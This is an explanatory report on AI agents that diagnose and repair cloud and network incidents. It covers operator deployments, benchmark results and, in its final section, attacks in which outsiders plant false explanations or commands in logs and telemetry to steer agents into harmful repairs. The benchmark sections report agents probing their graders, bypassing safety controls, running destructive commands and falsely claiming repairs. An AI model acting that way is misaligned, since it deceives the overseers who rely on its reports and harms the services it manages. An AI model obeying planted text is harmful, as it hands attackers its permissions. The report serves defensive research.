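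The researchers also tested BiAn on 357 past incidents. It ranked the faulty device first in 95.5% of them, compared with 86.3% for an existing tool that picks the device with the most alerts. In high-risk incidents its accuracy fell below 90%. The researchers chose non-trivial cases from a 17-month period in which a later review had confirmed the faulty device. If 202 incidents a week is typical, operators handled nearly 15,000 in that period, so the test covered about 2% of them. BiAn assumes that each incident has only one faulty device, and it cannot help with faults that trigger no alerts.

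Meta has taken a broader approach with Confucius, a framework on which its engineers build network-management applications. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Confucius divides a task into steps, maps the dependencies between them, and connects language models to Meta's existing tools. Critical operations go through both the company's established validation methods and new checks. The abstract lists no changes that need a person's approval. By 2025 Confucius had run for two years and supported more than 60 applications, which is evidence that Meta's engineers find it useful but not that the network has become more reliable.

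Telecom operators are generally at an earlier stage. The IETF draft proposal *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026) describes their network automation as mainly reactive and based on fixed policies.

Operators have published least about AI in DNS. A learned detector can flag an unusual pattern of queries, and a forecasting model can suggest how to divide traffic between data centres. But the most detailed public account of DNS control, AWS's description of its Planner and Enactors, covers a system that follows written rules. None of the deployments described here has a reported case of an agent editing live DNS records. However, Azure's command-line tool can edit DNS zones (the sets of records for a domain), so Azure SRE Agent could change a record without approval if a customer chose Autonomous mode and gave the agent's account rights over the zone.

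### One incident from alert to closure

Wang and colleagues replayed an Alibaba incident from before BiAn was deployed, so the operators' work can be compared with the system's. At 01:08:08, monitoring software detected heavy packet loss in a data centre. Over the next six minutes it reported that links to two core routers, B2 and B3, kept failing and recovering, and that B2 no longer answered test messages. Engineers first suspected a service update but ruled it out at 01:18. They identified B2 as the probable cause at 01:26:47, more than 18 minutes after the packet loss was detected. They then confirmed the cause by tracing traffic and had isolated the router by 01:30:28, about 22 minutes after detection.

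In the replay, BiAn took 28 seconds. Language models condensed the alerts from 11 monitoring tools into short summaries for each suspect device. Other models then checked each device for seven kinds of anomaly, such as congestion or an unstable link, and found four on B2 and three on B3. When scores are close, BiAn adds a map of the network and the order of events, because a fault often spreads from one device to its neighbours. It runs this last step three times and averages the rankings to reduce random variation, and in the replay B2 ranked first. The 28 seconds cover only the processing, not the several minutes the alerts took to arrive.

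BiAn stops at this hypothesis. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes four agents that would take the same incident through to the end. An intake agent would classify the packet loss and decide whether the system was allowed to handle it. A planning agent would propose isolating B2 and state in advance what counted as success and when to give up.

Before anything changed, safety software outside the language model would check which services depended on B2 and whether other routers could carry its traffic. With B3 also unstable, that check might well fail, in which case the system would block the action and call an engineer. If the check passed, an execution agent would save B2's configuration, isolate the router and record each step. A verification agent would then test the network and monitor it for a set period. If the packet loss continued, the verification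 agent would restore the saved configuration. Otherwise, it would add its evidence to the incident record, and the incident could be closed.

### Twenty-two systems and five grades of evidence

The audit by Zhao and colleagues, whose literature search ended in August 2026, compares what such systems may do with how well they have been tested. Only two of the 22 language-model systems can make changes, and the rest advise or investigate. The audit grades the evidence for each system from E1 to E4. It leaves out untested proposals, which are graded E0. Kephart and Chess's 2003 vision of self-managing computers would be graded E0.

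| Grade | Kind of evidence | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or idea | The 2003 vision of autonomic computing | Whether it works |
| E1 | Benchmarks, including deliberately injected faults | STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs cloud faults | How it handles failures that arise naturally |
| E2 | Past production incidents, analysed afterwards | Suggested causes and repairs for more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents | How it performs while an incident is still developing |
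| E3 | Deployment, shadow use or a user study | Nissist, tried by 20 on-call engineers on five incidents | Whether outcomes improved |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in live operation that measures recovery and harm | Narya, measured over 15 months | Whether the result holds for a wider set of actions |

The grade applies only to the part that researchers tested. RCACopilot, for example, has a data collector that Microsoft uses in production and a language model that infers an incident's cause from the collected data. The collector's deployment is not evidence that the model's diagnoses are right. Researchers tested FLASH, which automates the diagnosis of recurring incidents, on 250 production incidents, but they used prepared responses in place of live tool output.

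STRATUS and Nissist are the two systems with write access. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. Its user study did not examine rollback. STRATUS has a separate repair agent that can undo its own changes. Its designers guarantee that a failed repair will not leave the system worse off, but only if nothing else changes the system at the same time, every undo works exactly and the risk of each action stays within bounds. Neither STRATUS nor Nissist has E4 evidence. The only system that has it in the literature Zhao and colleagues reviewed is Narya, which is not built on a language model.

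Twelve of the 22 systems have some E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. Zhao and colleagues attribute this pattern to the risk of testing live changes, which exposes users to the errors the test is meant to measure, whereas a bad suggestion in a test harms nobody. Bilal and colleagues found the same pattern in their separate survey.

The audit also found no system at the level of a supervised operator, which makes each change after a person approves it. AWS DevOps Agent works this way when it makes changes, as does Azure SRE Agent in Review mode, so customers can buy a form of control for which the audit found no published evaluation. The audit covered research papers with a described method and excluded marketing claims, so the companies may have unpublished test results.

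### The report of no critical incidents

A June 2026 paper by Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking division, makes much stronger claims than most of the audited studies. It describes a system in use at an unnamed "major cloud provider". It reports that agents resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help and took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, with no critical incidents.

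The paper does not give the number of incidents behind these figures. It describes the deployment as lasting "multiple months" and the network as serving millions of customers, but neither fact reveals how often the agents acted. The number matters most for the claim of no critical incidents. If n independent actions cause no critical incident, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about:

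$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rate of critical incidents could be as high as one in 333 actions after 1,000 actions without one, but no higher than about one in 33,000 after 100,000. The paper is compatible with both risks, though an operator might accept only the lower one.

Malik's definition of success is also narrow. Under the heading of zero critical incidents, Malik writes that the safety framework stopped all potentially harmful actions from reaching production "without appropriate verification". This leaves open whether any verified action did harm. Malik says that unnecessary repairs had no visible effect on customers, but doesn't say whether the same was true of necessary repairs that went wrong. The paper reports that the system rolled back "a small percentage" of attempts.

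The 90% figure applies only to types of incident that the system supports. If 400 of 1,000 incidents were of supported types (invented figures), resolving 90% of those would mean resolving 360, or 36% of the total. The system also automatically reduces the agents' authority over any type of incident on which they fail too often. This is a sensible precaution, but it raises the success rate on the work that remains, so the rate is a poor guide to how the agents would do on anything else.

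Malik reports that resolution time fell by two orders of magnitude, from hours to minutes, compared with human-driven work, but does not explain how the human times were measured. If they include time that low-priority tickets spent waiting to be opened, a simple script that started immediately would save most of that time too. At Alibaba, predefined rules already deal with about 92% of anomalies. Comparing an agent only with people gives it credit for savings that conventional automation could have made. One of Malik's charts includes rule-based automation, but it shows only relative performance, without the underlying results.

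The paper is E3 evidence by Zhao and colleagues' definitions. It makes a reasonable case that a large operator has let agents make some live repairs, and it describes the safeguards in useful detail.

### Which comparison would show a benefit

Operators' reports can show that a system runs at full scale, what it costs, how fast it responds and whether staff keep using it. They can also reveal problems that would not appear in a laboratory. For instance, Alibaba's engineers found that agents left to plan their own analysis often repeated actions or failed to stop, so the engineers gave each agent a fixed role.

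Such reports are much weaker evidence about whether the AI caused an improvement. TM Forum's *How multi-agent AI is transforming network fault repair* describes a China Mobile project in which the time to locate a broken fibre fell from two hours to two minutes, and the time to restore 100 services fell from two hours to 20 minutes. It also reports that service interruptions became 83% shorter. This may be the same result as the faster restoration, because a fall from two hours to 20 minutes is also an 83% reduction. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as better sensors, new staff or easier faults.

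A fair test would randomly assign incidents to either the agent or the existing combination of rules and engineers, before anyone knew how hard each incident was. The operator would count every incident in its original group, even if the agent handed it to a person. Otherwise, the agent could improve its score by handing over the difficult ones. The main measure should be the time until users have normal service again. The operator would also record repeat failures, rollbacks and damage to other services over the following days. Someone who did not know which group had handled an incident would judge the outcome.

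This design is harder to use in large networks, because a repair in one place can move traffic to another and affect incidents in the other group. Operators could reduce the problem by assigning whole regions or weeks instead of single incidents, but they would then need a longer trial. The design is practical for narrow tasks. Narya's developers ran nine experiments in production. They could do this because the system had few possible actions and software could measure the result of each.

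A trial of this kind could detect a difference in ordinary repair times with perhaps a few hundred incidents, depending on how much the times vary. Comparing rates of rare, severe outages would take far more data. If engineers cause one such outage in every 10,000 changes (another invented figure), the agent would have to make about 30,000 changes without causing any before an operator could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. That calculation assumes that the agent's errors are independent, which may not be true of copies of one model.

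## Controlled tests of AI agents on infrastructure faults

Researchers can test AI agents by building a working copy of a cloud service or network and breaking it in a known way. They can repeat the same fault to compare how different agents, or people, handle it, which operators cannot do with a live incident. They can also let an agent make dangerous changes, since no customers depend on the copy.

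### How a test is built

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets 90 problems for agents that repair cloud services. The test software starts an application, such as a hotel-booking site, on Kubernetes and sends it artificial user traffic. It then introduces a fault, for instance by changing the network port in one service's configuration. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and inspect and change the system with kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes. It submits a written diagnosis, then tries to repair the fault, and it times out after 30 minutes.

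A separate language model grades each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdicts agreed with a human expert's 95% of the time. Ordinary software grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

The choice of fault affects what a test can measure. Some tests use a tool that keeps killing programs or dropping packets, and the only remedy is to stop the tool. SREGym instead plants defects such as wrong settings and faulty code. It can also add noise, meaning short disturbances that are unrelated to the defects and clear up by themselves.

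To create one metastable failure, Clark and colleagues configure a hotel-booking service to abandon any call after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. They send 3,000 requests per second and briefly overload the processors, which starts a retry storm. Because each request can arrive up to 31 times, the service would need capacity for 93,000 requests per second to be certain of recovering, according to Huang and colleagues' formula.

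A repair test is useful only if an agent that does nothing fails it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries out every task in advance to confirm that a known correct repair passes and that taking no action fails.

### Detection, localisation, diagnosis and mitigation

Suppose a wrong port setting stops a shop's customers from logging in. An agent detects the fault if it reports that something is wrong, and localises it if it names the login service. It diagnoses the fault if it identifies the port setting as the cause, and mitigates it if it gets logins working again.

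AI agents' scores tend to fall from detection to localisation, diagnosis and repair because the later stages are harder. Detection needs only a visible symptom. Localisation is harder because a fault in one service can cause errors in many others. A diagnosis has to explain the mechanism, and a repair has to work on the running system without breaking anything else. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) presents NIKA, a network test in which an agent using GPT-5 scored 89.0% for detection, 68.7% for localisation and 55.3% for finding the root cause. NIKA does not test repairs.

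An agent that finds the cause of an incident may choose the wrong remedy. In R2Act, a test reported by Fu and colleagues, between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

Agents can also restore a service without understanding the fault. The table shows this for the repair agent STRATUS, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in SREGym without noise. The figures are percentages of all its runs, calculated from the rates Clark and colleagues report.

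| | Service restored | Service not restored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 54.8 | 6.7 | 61.5 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 23.7 | 14.8 | 38.5 |
| Total | 78.5 | 21.5 | 100 |

STRATUS restored the service after a wrong diagnosis in nearly a quarter of its runs. Clark and colleagues found that the agents sometimes did this by matching a familiar symptom to a remedy that happened to work, and sometimes by noticing that the failure persisted and trying something else. STRATUS averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Each extra attempt does little harm in a test but could damage a live service.

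### Scores on cloud faults

Two earlier tests, AIOpsLab and ITBench, date from 2025. AIOpsLab treats detection, localisation, diagnosis and mitigation as separate tasks, although in a real incident each step depends on the one before. Recent agents handle many of the faults in these tests. Clark and colleagues took 34 problems from the two tests. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired the fault in 83.3% of its noise-free runs on these problems.

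Some of the older scores overstate how well agents repair faults. ITBench counts a repair as successful when the alert clears, so an agent could pass eight of its 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, without removing the defect.

SREGym added 13 problems with types of failure missing from the older tests, including hardware faults and metastable failures. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent both diagnosed the fault correctly and repaired it. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, while STRATUS was built for operations.

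| Agent and model | All 90 problems, no noise | All 90 problems, with noise | The 13 new kinds, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 28.2 |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8 | 39.6 | 17.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3 | 45.9 | 15.4 |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4 | 26.7 | 10.3 |

Noise mainly hurt diagnosis, because agents tended to seize on the first abnormality they found. Claude Code's score on the new kinds of failure, however, rose from 28.2% without noise to 48.7% with it. Noise is unlikely to make an agent better, and each figure comes from only 39 runs, so the scores for these failures are uncertain. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

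Incident-Arena, from autumn 2026, tests newer agents under stricter rules. A repair counts only if the service performs normally for three minutes under fresh traffic after the agent stops, and if the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the event that triggered the fault. Incident-Arena has only 20 tasks, built on two real business applications and a workplace chat system with 45 services. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with ten combinations of model and agent software, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu.

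The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. If every incident had that chance of success, the agent would repair three in a row 27% of the time. Some failures did not reflect a lack of skill, because models occasionally refused a task on cybersecurity grounds and the researchers counted a refusal as a failure if it persisted through three retries.

Tests based on recorded telemetry can cover more incidents, but the agent cannot try a repair. ORCA-bench has 884 recorded incidents and 195 cases in which nothing is wrong. Fu and colleagues report that the weakest model tested on it invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. They also cite Cloud-OpsBench, where root-cause accuracy was 76% but only 38% of diagnoses met the test's standard for supporting evidence. An engineer would have trouble telling whether such a diagnosis was justified or a lucky guess.

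### One failed repair, step by step

In one SREGym problem, the test software removes an environment variable (a setting supplied from outside the program's code) from the frontend of a demonstration online shop. Without the variable, the frontend cannot send requests that the shop needs. The fix is to restore it.

An agent usually inspects the system before changing it. Across all the problems, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran about 23 read-only kubectl commands before its first change. Most of these were `kubectl get`, which shows the state of the system's parts, or `kubectl logs`, which prints a program's messages.

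In the shop, STRATUS found another component with a low memory limit and submitted that as the cause, although the limit was unrelated to the fault. It then raised the limit by editing the live configuration, typically with `kubectl patch`. The shop remained broken because the variable was still missing.

The agents made the decisive mistake before the edit, when diagnosing the fault. Neither STRATUS nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run, and Claude Code attributed the fault to the shop's request-tracing system. Once an agent had settled on a cause, it tended to treat later evidence as support for that cause.

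STRATUS also left behind a change to a component that had not caused the failure. In a live system, a higher memory limit could let one program take memory that others need. An engineer taking over would have to work out that the edit was irrelevant and decide whether to undo it. This is a small example of the problem Hochstein fears, in which failed repairs give people more to sort out.

More evidence did not always help agents find the cause. In another problem, the test software set a wrong password on a database. One agent repeatedly considered the command that sets the password and had evidence that the network connection worked while the database login failed, but it still attributed the failure to a shortage of memory.

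Agents also struggled with metastable failures, which had two interacting causes. No agent identified both causes in any of these problems, although some restored service by correcting a setting and restarting the affected programs. In one case, a runtime setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory, while a resource limit left them no spare capacity. One agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that someone had configured the network to slow their traffic. It proposed removing a network rule that did not exist, and it never restarted the overloaded programs.

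### Faults and configuration changes in networks

To test agents on network faults, researchers use emulators, which run real routing software in containers joined by virtual links. NIKA can produce 640 incidents from 54 kinds of fault, and its developers tested agents twice on each of 150 incidents. Performance depended heavily on the kind of fault. GPT-5 localised 97% of link failures but only 58% of problems caused by competition for resources, which often slow traffic without breaking the connection. Localisation also became less accurate as the average network size grew from 11 nodes to 101.

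*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) reused NIKA's tools and its GPT-5 agent in a test with 200 scenarios. When a user's ticket correctly described the symptoms of a real fault, the agent scored 0.94 out of 1. This does not show progress over its 55.3% for root causes in NIKA, because NIKA's agents start without a ticket and must match set labels for the fault, while FaulT-Bench gives partial credit and also marks the quality of the explanation.

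In 72 of FaulT-Bench's scenarios, the network is healthy but a ticket describes a fault. The three agents reported a fault in 24%, 16% and 11% of the runs in which they gave an answer. These false alarms could not have appeared in NIKA, because all its incidents contain a real fault, so a program that always reported one would get a perfect detection score.

The agents usually established that the user's complaint was false, but then kept looking until they found some harmless feature of the network to blame. Claude Code had the lowest rate of false diagnoses on the standard tickets, at 11%, but its rate rose to 74% when the ticket was vague and contained no addresses or device names. It also failed to answer within its 20-turn limit in 49% of those runs.

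Such mistakes could become common if many tickets are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of a company's 1,000 tickets describe faults that do not exist. At FaulT-Bench's average rate of 17%, an agent would diagnose 51 faults in healthy networks. With write access, it might then try to repair equipment that was working.

In other tests, agents must change a network that has no fault. The earlier NetConfEval has models translate written requirements into configuration without operating a live network. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) had an agent add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two and remove one. They varied only the agent's interface. One version of the agent typed commands into each device's shell, while the other submitted structured requests to software that checked the change and could roll it back.

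The agent with the shell failed in all six trials, and the agent with the structured interface succeeded in all six. If the interfaces were equally good, six differences in the same direction would occur by chance with probability:

$$p = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031$$

The agent with the shell always reached its 40-step limit with about 85% of the required connections in place. The other agent needed three steps. Part of its advantage came from engineering the researchers built into the interface, and six trials of one task with one model are too few to estimate the benefit for other tasks or models.

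### Harm to healthy components

A successful repair can still damage other services. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) measures this damage as the percentage of previously unaffected services that deteriorate after a repair. It covers five kinds of failure, with 100 trials for each.

| Method | Trials that recovered | Healthy services degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | 64% | 25.6% |
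| Written rules | 66% | 19.8% |
| Language model whose repairs are first tried in a sandbox | 87.4% | 5.2% |

With 20 healthy services, a rate of 25.6% would mean damage to about five. The written rules also caused considerable damage, so it is fairer to say that the unrestricted model's rate was 5.8 percentage points higher than theirs. Restricting the model to a set list of actions, without a sandbox, reduced the damage to 14.2%.

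These percentages depend on how harm is defined. The study above counts a service as healthy if its slowest responses stay within 20% of their earlier level and fewer than 1% of requests fail. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) counts an action as harmful if it worsens a service's performance by more than 10% for over 30 seconds. Some of its harm estimates also come from a deliberately pessimistic simulation, which gives higher rates than its live experiments. Because of these differences, the two studies' figures cannot be compared directly.

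In Incident-Arena, a trial fails if the agent damages protected data or changes anything outside the permitted area, even if the service recovers. An agent therefore cannot pass by emptying a queue of waiting work or turning away traffic. The main score does not report harm as a separate percentage. Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. It is one of the few comparisons with people, though it covers only database faults.

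Unsafe commands are harder to count, because whether a command is dangerous depends on the situation. In *InfraBench* (2026), reviewers of the action logs from 515 trials flagged 27 actions. Three were destructive file operations, and two bypassed safety controls or permissions. In the other 22, agents probed the software that was grading them, and 19 of these came from a single database task. The low number of destructive actions is weak evidence of safety, because the records do not show that reviewers examined every action.

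Bracciale and colleagues found no damage to other customers' services in any of their 88 reported runs. They attribute this to the network, which kept each customer's traffic separate, and to agents that gave up instead of forcing a change. Even if all the runs were comparable, the damage rate could be as high as 3.4% under the rule used earlier. The researchers consider one damaging run in 100,000 a suitable standard for network operators. Showing that agents meet it would take about 300,000 runs without damage.

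Several prominent tests do not look for damage elsewhere. For the cloud tests, the table follows Fu and colleagues' classification.

| Test | Agent carries out changes | Checks for damage elsewhere | Includes healthy systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Yes | No | Partly |
| ITBench | Yes | No | No |
| SREGym | Yes | No | No |
| InfraBench | Yes | Partly | No |
| DBA-Bench | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident-Arena | Yes | Yes | No |
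| ORCA-bench | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| NIKA | No | Only delay and packet loss during diagnosis | No |
| FaulT-Bench | No, it grades written proposals | No | Yes |
| ANI-Gamut | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |

A test marked "no" can still catch some kinds of damage. For example, SREGym's final check would catch a repair that stopped the application from answering requests. But none of the repair tests in the table fully covers cases where the agent should leave a healthy system alone, and FaulT-Bench suggests that agents often get these cases wrong.

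### Repeated runs and false claims of repair

The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In FaulT-Bench, scores for 8% of the combinations of agent and scenario differed between runs by at least half the maximum score. Tseng and colleagues therefore averaged three runs, but an operator facing a live incident cannot average out a bad first attempt.

Some published scores hide this variation by counting the best of several attempts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, report that their system solved 66.3% of 86 AIOpsLab tasks at least once in five tries. An agent with only a 20% chance of success on every try would do about as well:

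$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

Yang and colleagues also report average single-attempt scores on 63 of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.3%, and their own much smaller model scored 42.9% after training on the other 23 tasks. Single-attempt scores are more relevant to live repairs, because a failed first attempt may change the system before the second begins.

There is much less data on how often agents claim a repair that did not work. SREGym's agents signal when they have finished, but its overall repair score combines wrong claims of success with runs that timed out. Incident-Arena classifies failures more precisely, separating agents that never declared themselves finished from those whose repair worked when they did but failed afterwards. Fu and colleagues also confirmed that their checks reject reports of repairs that never happened. A false report of success may delay staff who would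 have stepped in if the agent had admitted failure.

### What simulated faults leave out

Researchers can inject only faults they know how to create. SREGym's 90 problems cover 2.5% of the combinations of fault and component that its software could produce, and even the full set would contain only known types of fault. Nobody could have injected the clash between AWS's two Enactors without first thinking of it. Agents scored lower on SREGym's new kinds of failure, which suggests that skill with familiar faults may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

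The copies are also small. SREGym runs on three worker machines, and FaulT-Bench's largest network has 32 devices. Bracciale and colleagues estimate that a large production network holds between 100,000 and a million configuration items, many of which share resources, so a careless change can damage more in production than in a test. Emulators also miss faults that appear only on very fast links or specialised hardware.

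Artificial traffic does not behave like real users, who may reload a page, switch to another service or call support. The tests are also short. Incident-Arena gives an agent one hour, which is not enough time to reproduce a chain of failures like the one at AWS. Damage that takes a day to appear, such as a backup that no longer runs, could go unnoticed.

Most test problems contain one main fault. SREGym includes some problems with several faults, but these are much simpler than Microsoft's November 2026 outage. Agents in SREGym often found one cause of a compound failure and missed the rest.

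Scores may also rise because developers tune their agents to a test. Companies have already used SREGym when launching commercial products, including Datadog's Scout 1.0. Yang and colleagues' system applies lessons from failed AIOpsLab attempts when it tries again. This could help with recurring incidents, but it makes the scores a poorer guide to how the system would handle unfamiliar ones. Published problems can also enter a model's training data. Fu and colleagues reduce that risk by inventing new faults and blocking access to sites that host the applications' code.

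The tests may understate what an agent can do in a company that has prepared for it. An agent in production might have repair manuals, records of similar incidents, the company's own monitoring tools (as BiAn does at Alibaba) and an engineer to ask. Most agents in these tests have to investigate an unfamiliar system alone.

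## Tests in which an agent's information is manipulated

In the tests described so far, an agent's evidence could be noisy or incomplete, and some of FaulT-Bench's tickets were wrong, but nobody was trying to make the agent do harm. A real attacker might try, because an operations agent may hold permissions that the attacker lacks, and it reads text that outsiders can influence.

### How outsiders can reach an operations agent

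Web servers log the requests they receive, including parts the sender chooses, such as the address requested or the name typed into a login form. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a provider that records these details faithfully, as it should, also passes the sender's words to every program that reads the log. A language model reading the log receives those words as plain text among the genuine evidence. According to *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), any user whose input causes an error can usually get text into a log, because error messages tend to repeat the input.

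Attackers can exploit false data, hidden instructions and excessive access, and these affect conventional automation and agents differently.

| Problem | Conventional automation | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| False measurements, such as a misleading health signal | May trigger the wrong one of its programmed responses | May reach a wrong diagnosis and choose a harmful repair |
| Instructions hidden in text | No effect, unless a programming error lets text run as code | May take any action that its tools and permissions allow |
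| Stolen or over-broad credentials | A thief can use them directly | A thief can use them directly, or an outsider can get the agent to use them |

Planted text and over-powerful credentials can combine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on Kubernetes, assumes that once planted text has worked, the attacker controls which tools the agent uses and how. The agent's credentials then determine how much damage the attacker can do. Planted text could also send an agent looking for an over-powerful token like the one in the PocketOS case. Some LogJack texts try to make the agent widen a role's access rights or reveal credentials.

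Planted text can also persist after the incident in which the agent first read it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a web agent saved instructions from one manipulated product page to its memory and later recalled them on other sites. An operations agent that stores lessons from past incidents could have the same weakness.

### A false explanation in the telemetry

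In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider with no privileged access or inside knowledge could steer an agent into a harmful repair. They tested two agent designs, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on AIOpsLab's social network, online shop and hotel-booking site.

The applications had no faults at the start. The attack software sent requests that caused enough errors to set off an alert, which activated the agent. The same requests placed text in the telemetry that the agent read. This text gave a false but plausible explanation for the errors and suggested a remedy that would weaken the system. Depending on the trial, the remedy was to add an untrusted software source, restore a version with known security flaws or loosen a security setting.

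The attack succeeded in 90% of 180 trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Among the sites, the rate was lowest on the hotel site, at 82%, because the only telemetry outsiders could influence there garbled their text. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 trials in which a GPT-4.1 agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert.

Pasquini and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the agent's final remedy matched the attacker's. A separate language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The 90% figure therefore measures how often agents proposed the harmful remedy on isolated test systems, and an engineer might have rejected some of those proposals. However, the agents often made the false explanation more convincing by adding true details they had looked up,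 such as the exact version of the server software.

Planted text that told the model to ignore its instructions, a more familiar kind of attack, failed every time, even in the configuration that had been easiest to manipulate. The agent recognised about half of these attacks as malicious and ignored most of the rest. Training a model to refuse obvious commands evidently does not teach it to doubt a false diagnosis.

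### Planted commands and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on models from 2026. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for Kubernetes, says its authors know of no live test of such agents that includes deliberately misleading material.

LogJack is the closest follow-up, but it tests a different attack, in which the text contains a specific command, usually presented as part of an error message or repair guide. In April 2026 Shah tried 32 such texts five times each on eight models. The test software intercepted dangerous commands before they could run. The figures below are percentages of trials.

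| Model | Issued the planted command | Same, when told only to report | Issued any dangerous command | Same, with harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 30.0 | 99.4 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.9 | 88.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 0 | 62.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 0.6 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 0 | 57.5 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 18 |
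| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. It never did so with harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued other dangerous commands no more often than it did with harmless logs, so those commands are not evidence of manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted text as suspicious but still issued the command after removing its most obviously malicious part.

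These rates cannot be compared directly with the 90% above, because LogJack's main measure counts only word-for-word copies of the command. They do show large differences between models. Even a low rate may be too high when attempts are cheap. With 160 trials and no successes, Sonnet's true rate could still be about 2%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would probably succeed at least once:

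$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%$$

An AI assistant that cannot change anything can still be misled into hiding a problem. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted text in security log records of attacks and had GPT-4o-mini analyse the logs. Without defences, forged administrator notes led the model to label 68% of the malicious entries as benign. Text that imitated the log's formatting corrupted 96% of the model's summaries, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down. Staff who relied on such a summary might respond too late.

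### False inputs to conventional automation

Conventional automation is also easily misled by false data. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that incorrect inputs to the software that chooses routes were the root cause of more than a third of all major outages in a large cloud provider's network between 2019 and 2024. In one case, a faulty update built a map of the network before all the routers had replied, leaving out about a third of the available capacity. The controller calculated the best routes for that map, which caused congestion. Bugs caused these errors, but an attacker who could falsify the same inputs might cause similar damage.

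The agents in the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues could use a general command line, so a false explanation could lead them to install software or change security settings, whereas a routing controller given false information can still only choose routes. But an agent may notice that a log entry makes no sense, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did, while a controller with fixed rules catches only the kinds of error its programmers anticipated.

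### Defences and the attacks they faced

Researchers have tested several defences, though under very different conditions. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes one that replaces ordinary logs with signed records of changes in a system's state.

| Defence | Result | What it was tested against |
|---|---|---|
| Removing outsiders' text from telemetry (AIOpsShield) | No attack succeeded | The false-explanation attack, unchanged |
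| Marking log fields as untrusted data | Average success fell from 26.6% to 17.3% | Fixed types of planted text, on GPT-4o-mini |
| Signed records, with free text kept apart | No successes in 50 trials per configuration | Fixed texts, on models from 2024 |
| Commercial filters for planted instructions | Google's caught none of 32 texts, Microsoft's caught one | LogJack's texts |
| Comparing inputs with a second source (CrossCheck) | Found the one known bad input in four weeks, with no false alarms | Bugs in a live network, with no attacker |
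| Telling the agent only to report | At most 1.9% issued the planted command, except Llama at 30% | LogJack's texts |

None of these tests involved an attacker who studied the defence and redesigned the attack to beat it. Shah cites earlier research on AI agents in general, in which adaptive attacks of this kind got past all eight defences tested.

AIOpsShield, by Pasquini and colleagues, cleans telemetry before an agent reads it. It first sends a harmless marker through an application's public entry points and records where the marker appears in the telemetry. When the agent requests a log, the software replaces any text in those places with a label such as "User#12". Engineers can still read the original log.

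The perfect result is not conclusive, because AIOpsShield searches for entry points with the same tools as the attack. Any entry point those tools miss would be absent from both the attack and the defence. The researchers suggest that engineers use their knowledge of the application to fill such gaps. They also acknowledge that AIOpsShield cannot protect against a malicious tool or other poisoned sources, and may miss text in logs that lack a regular structure.

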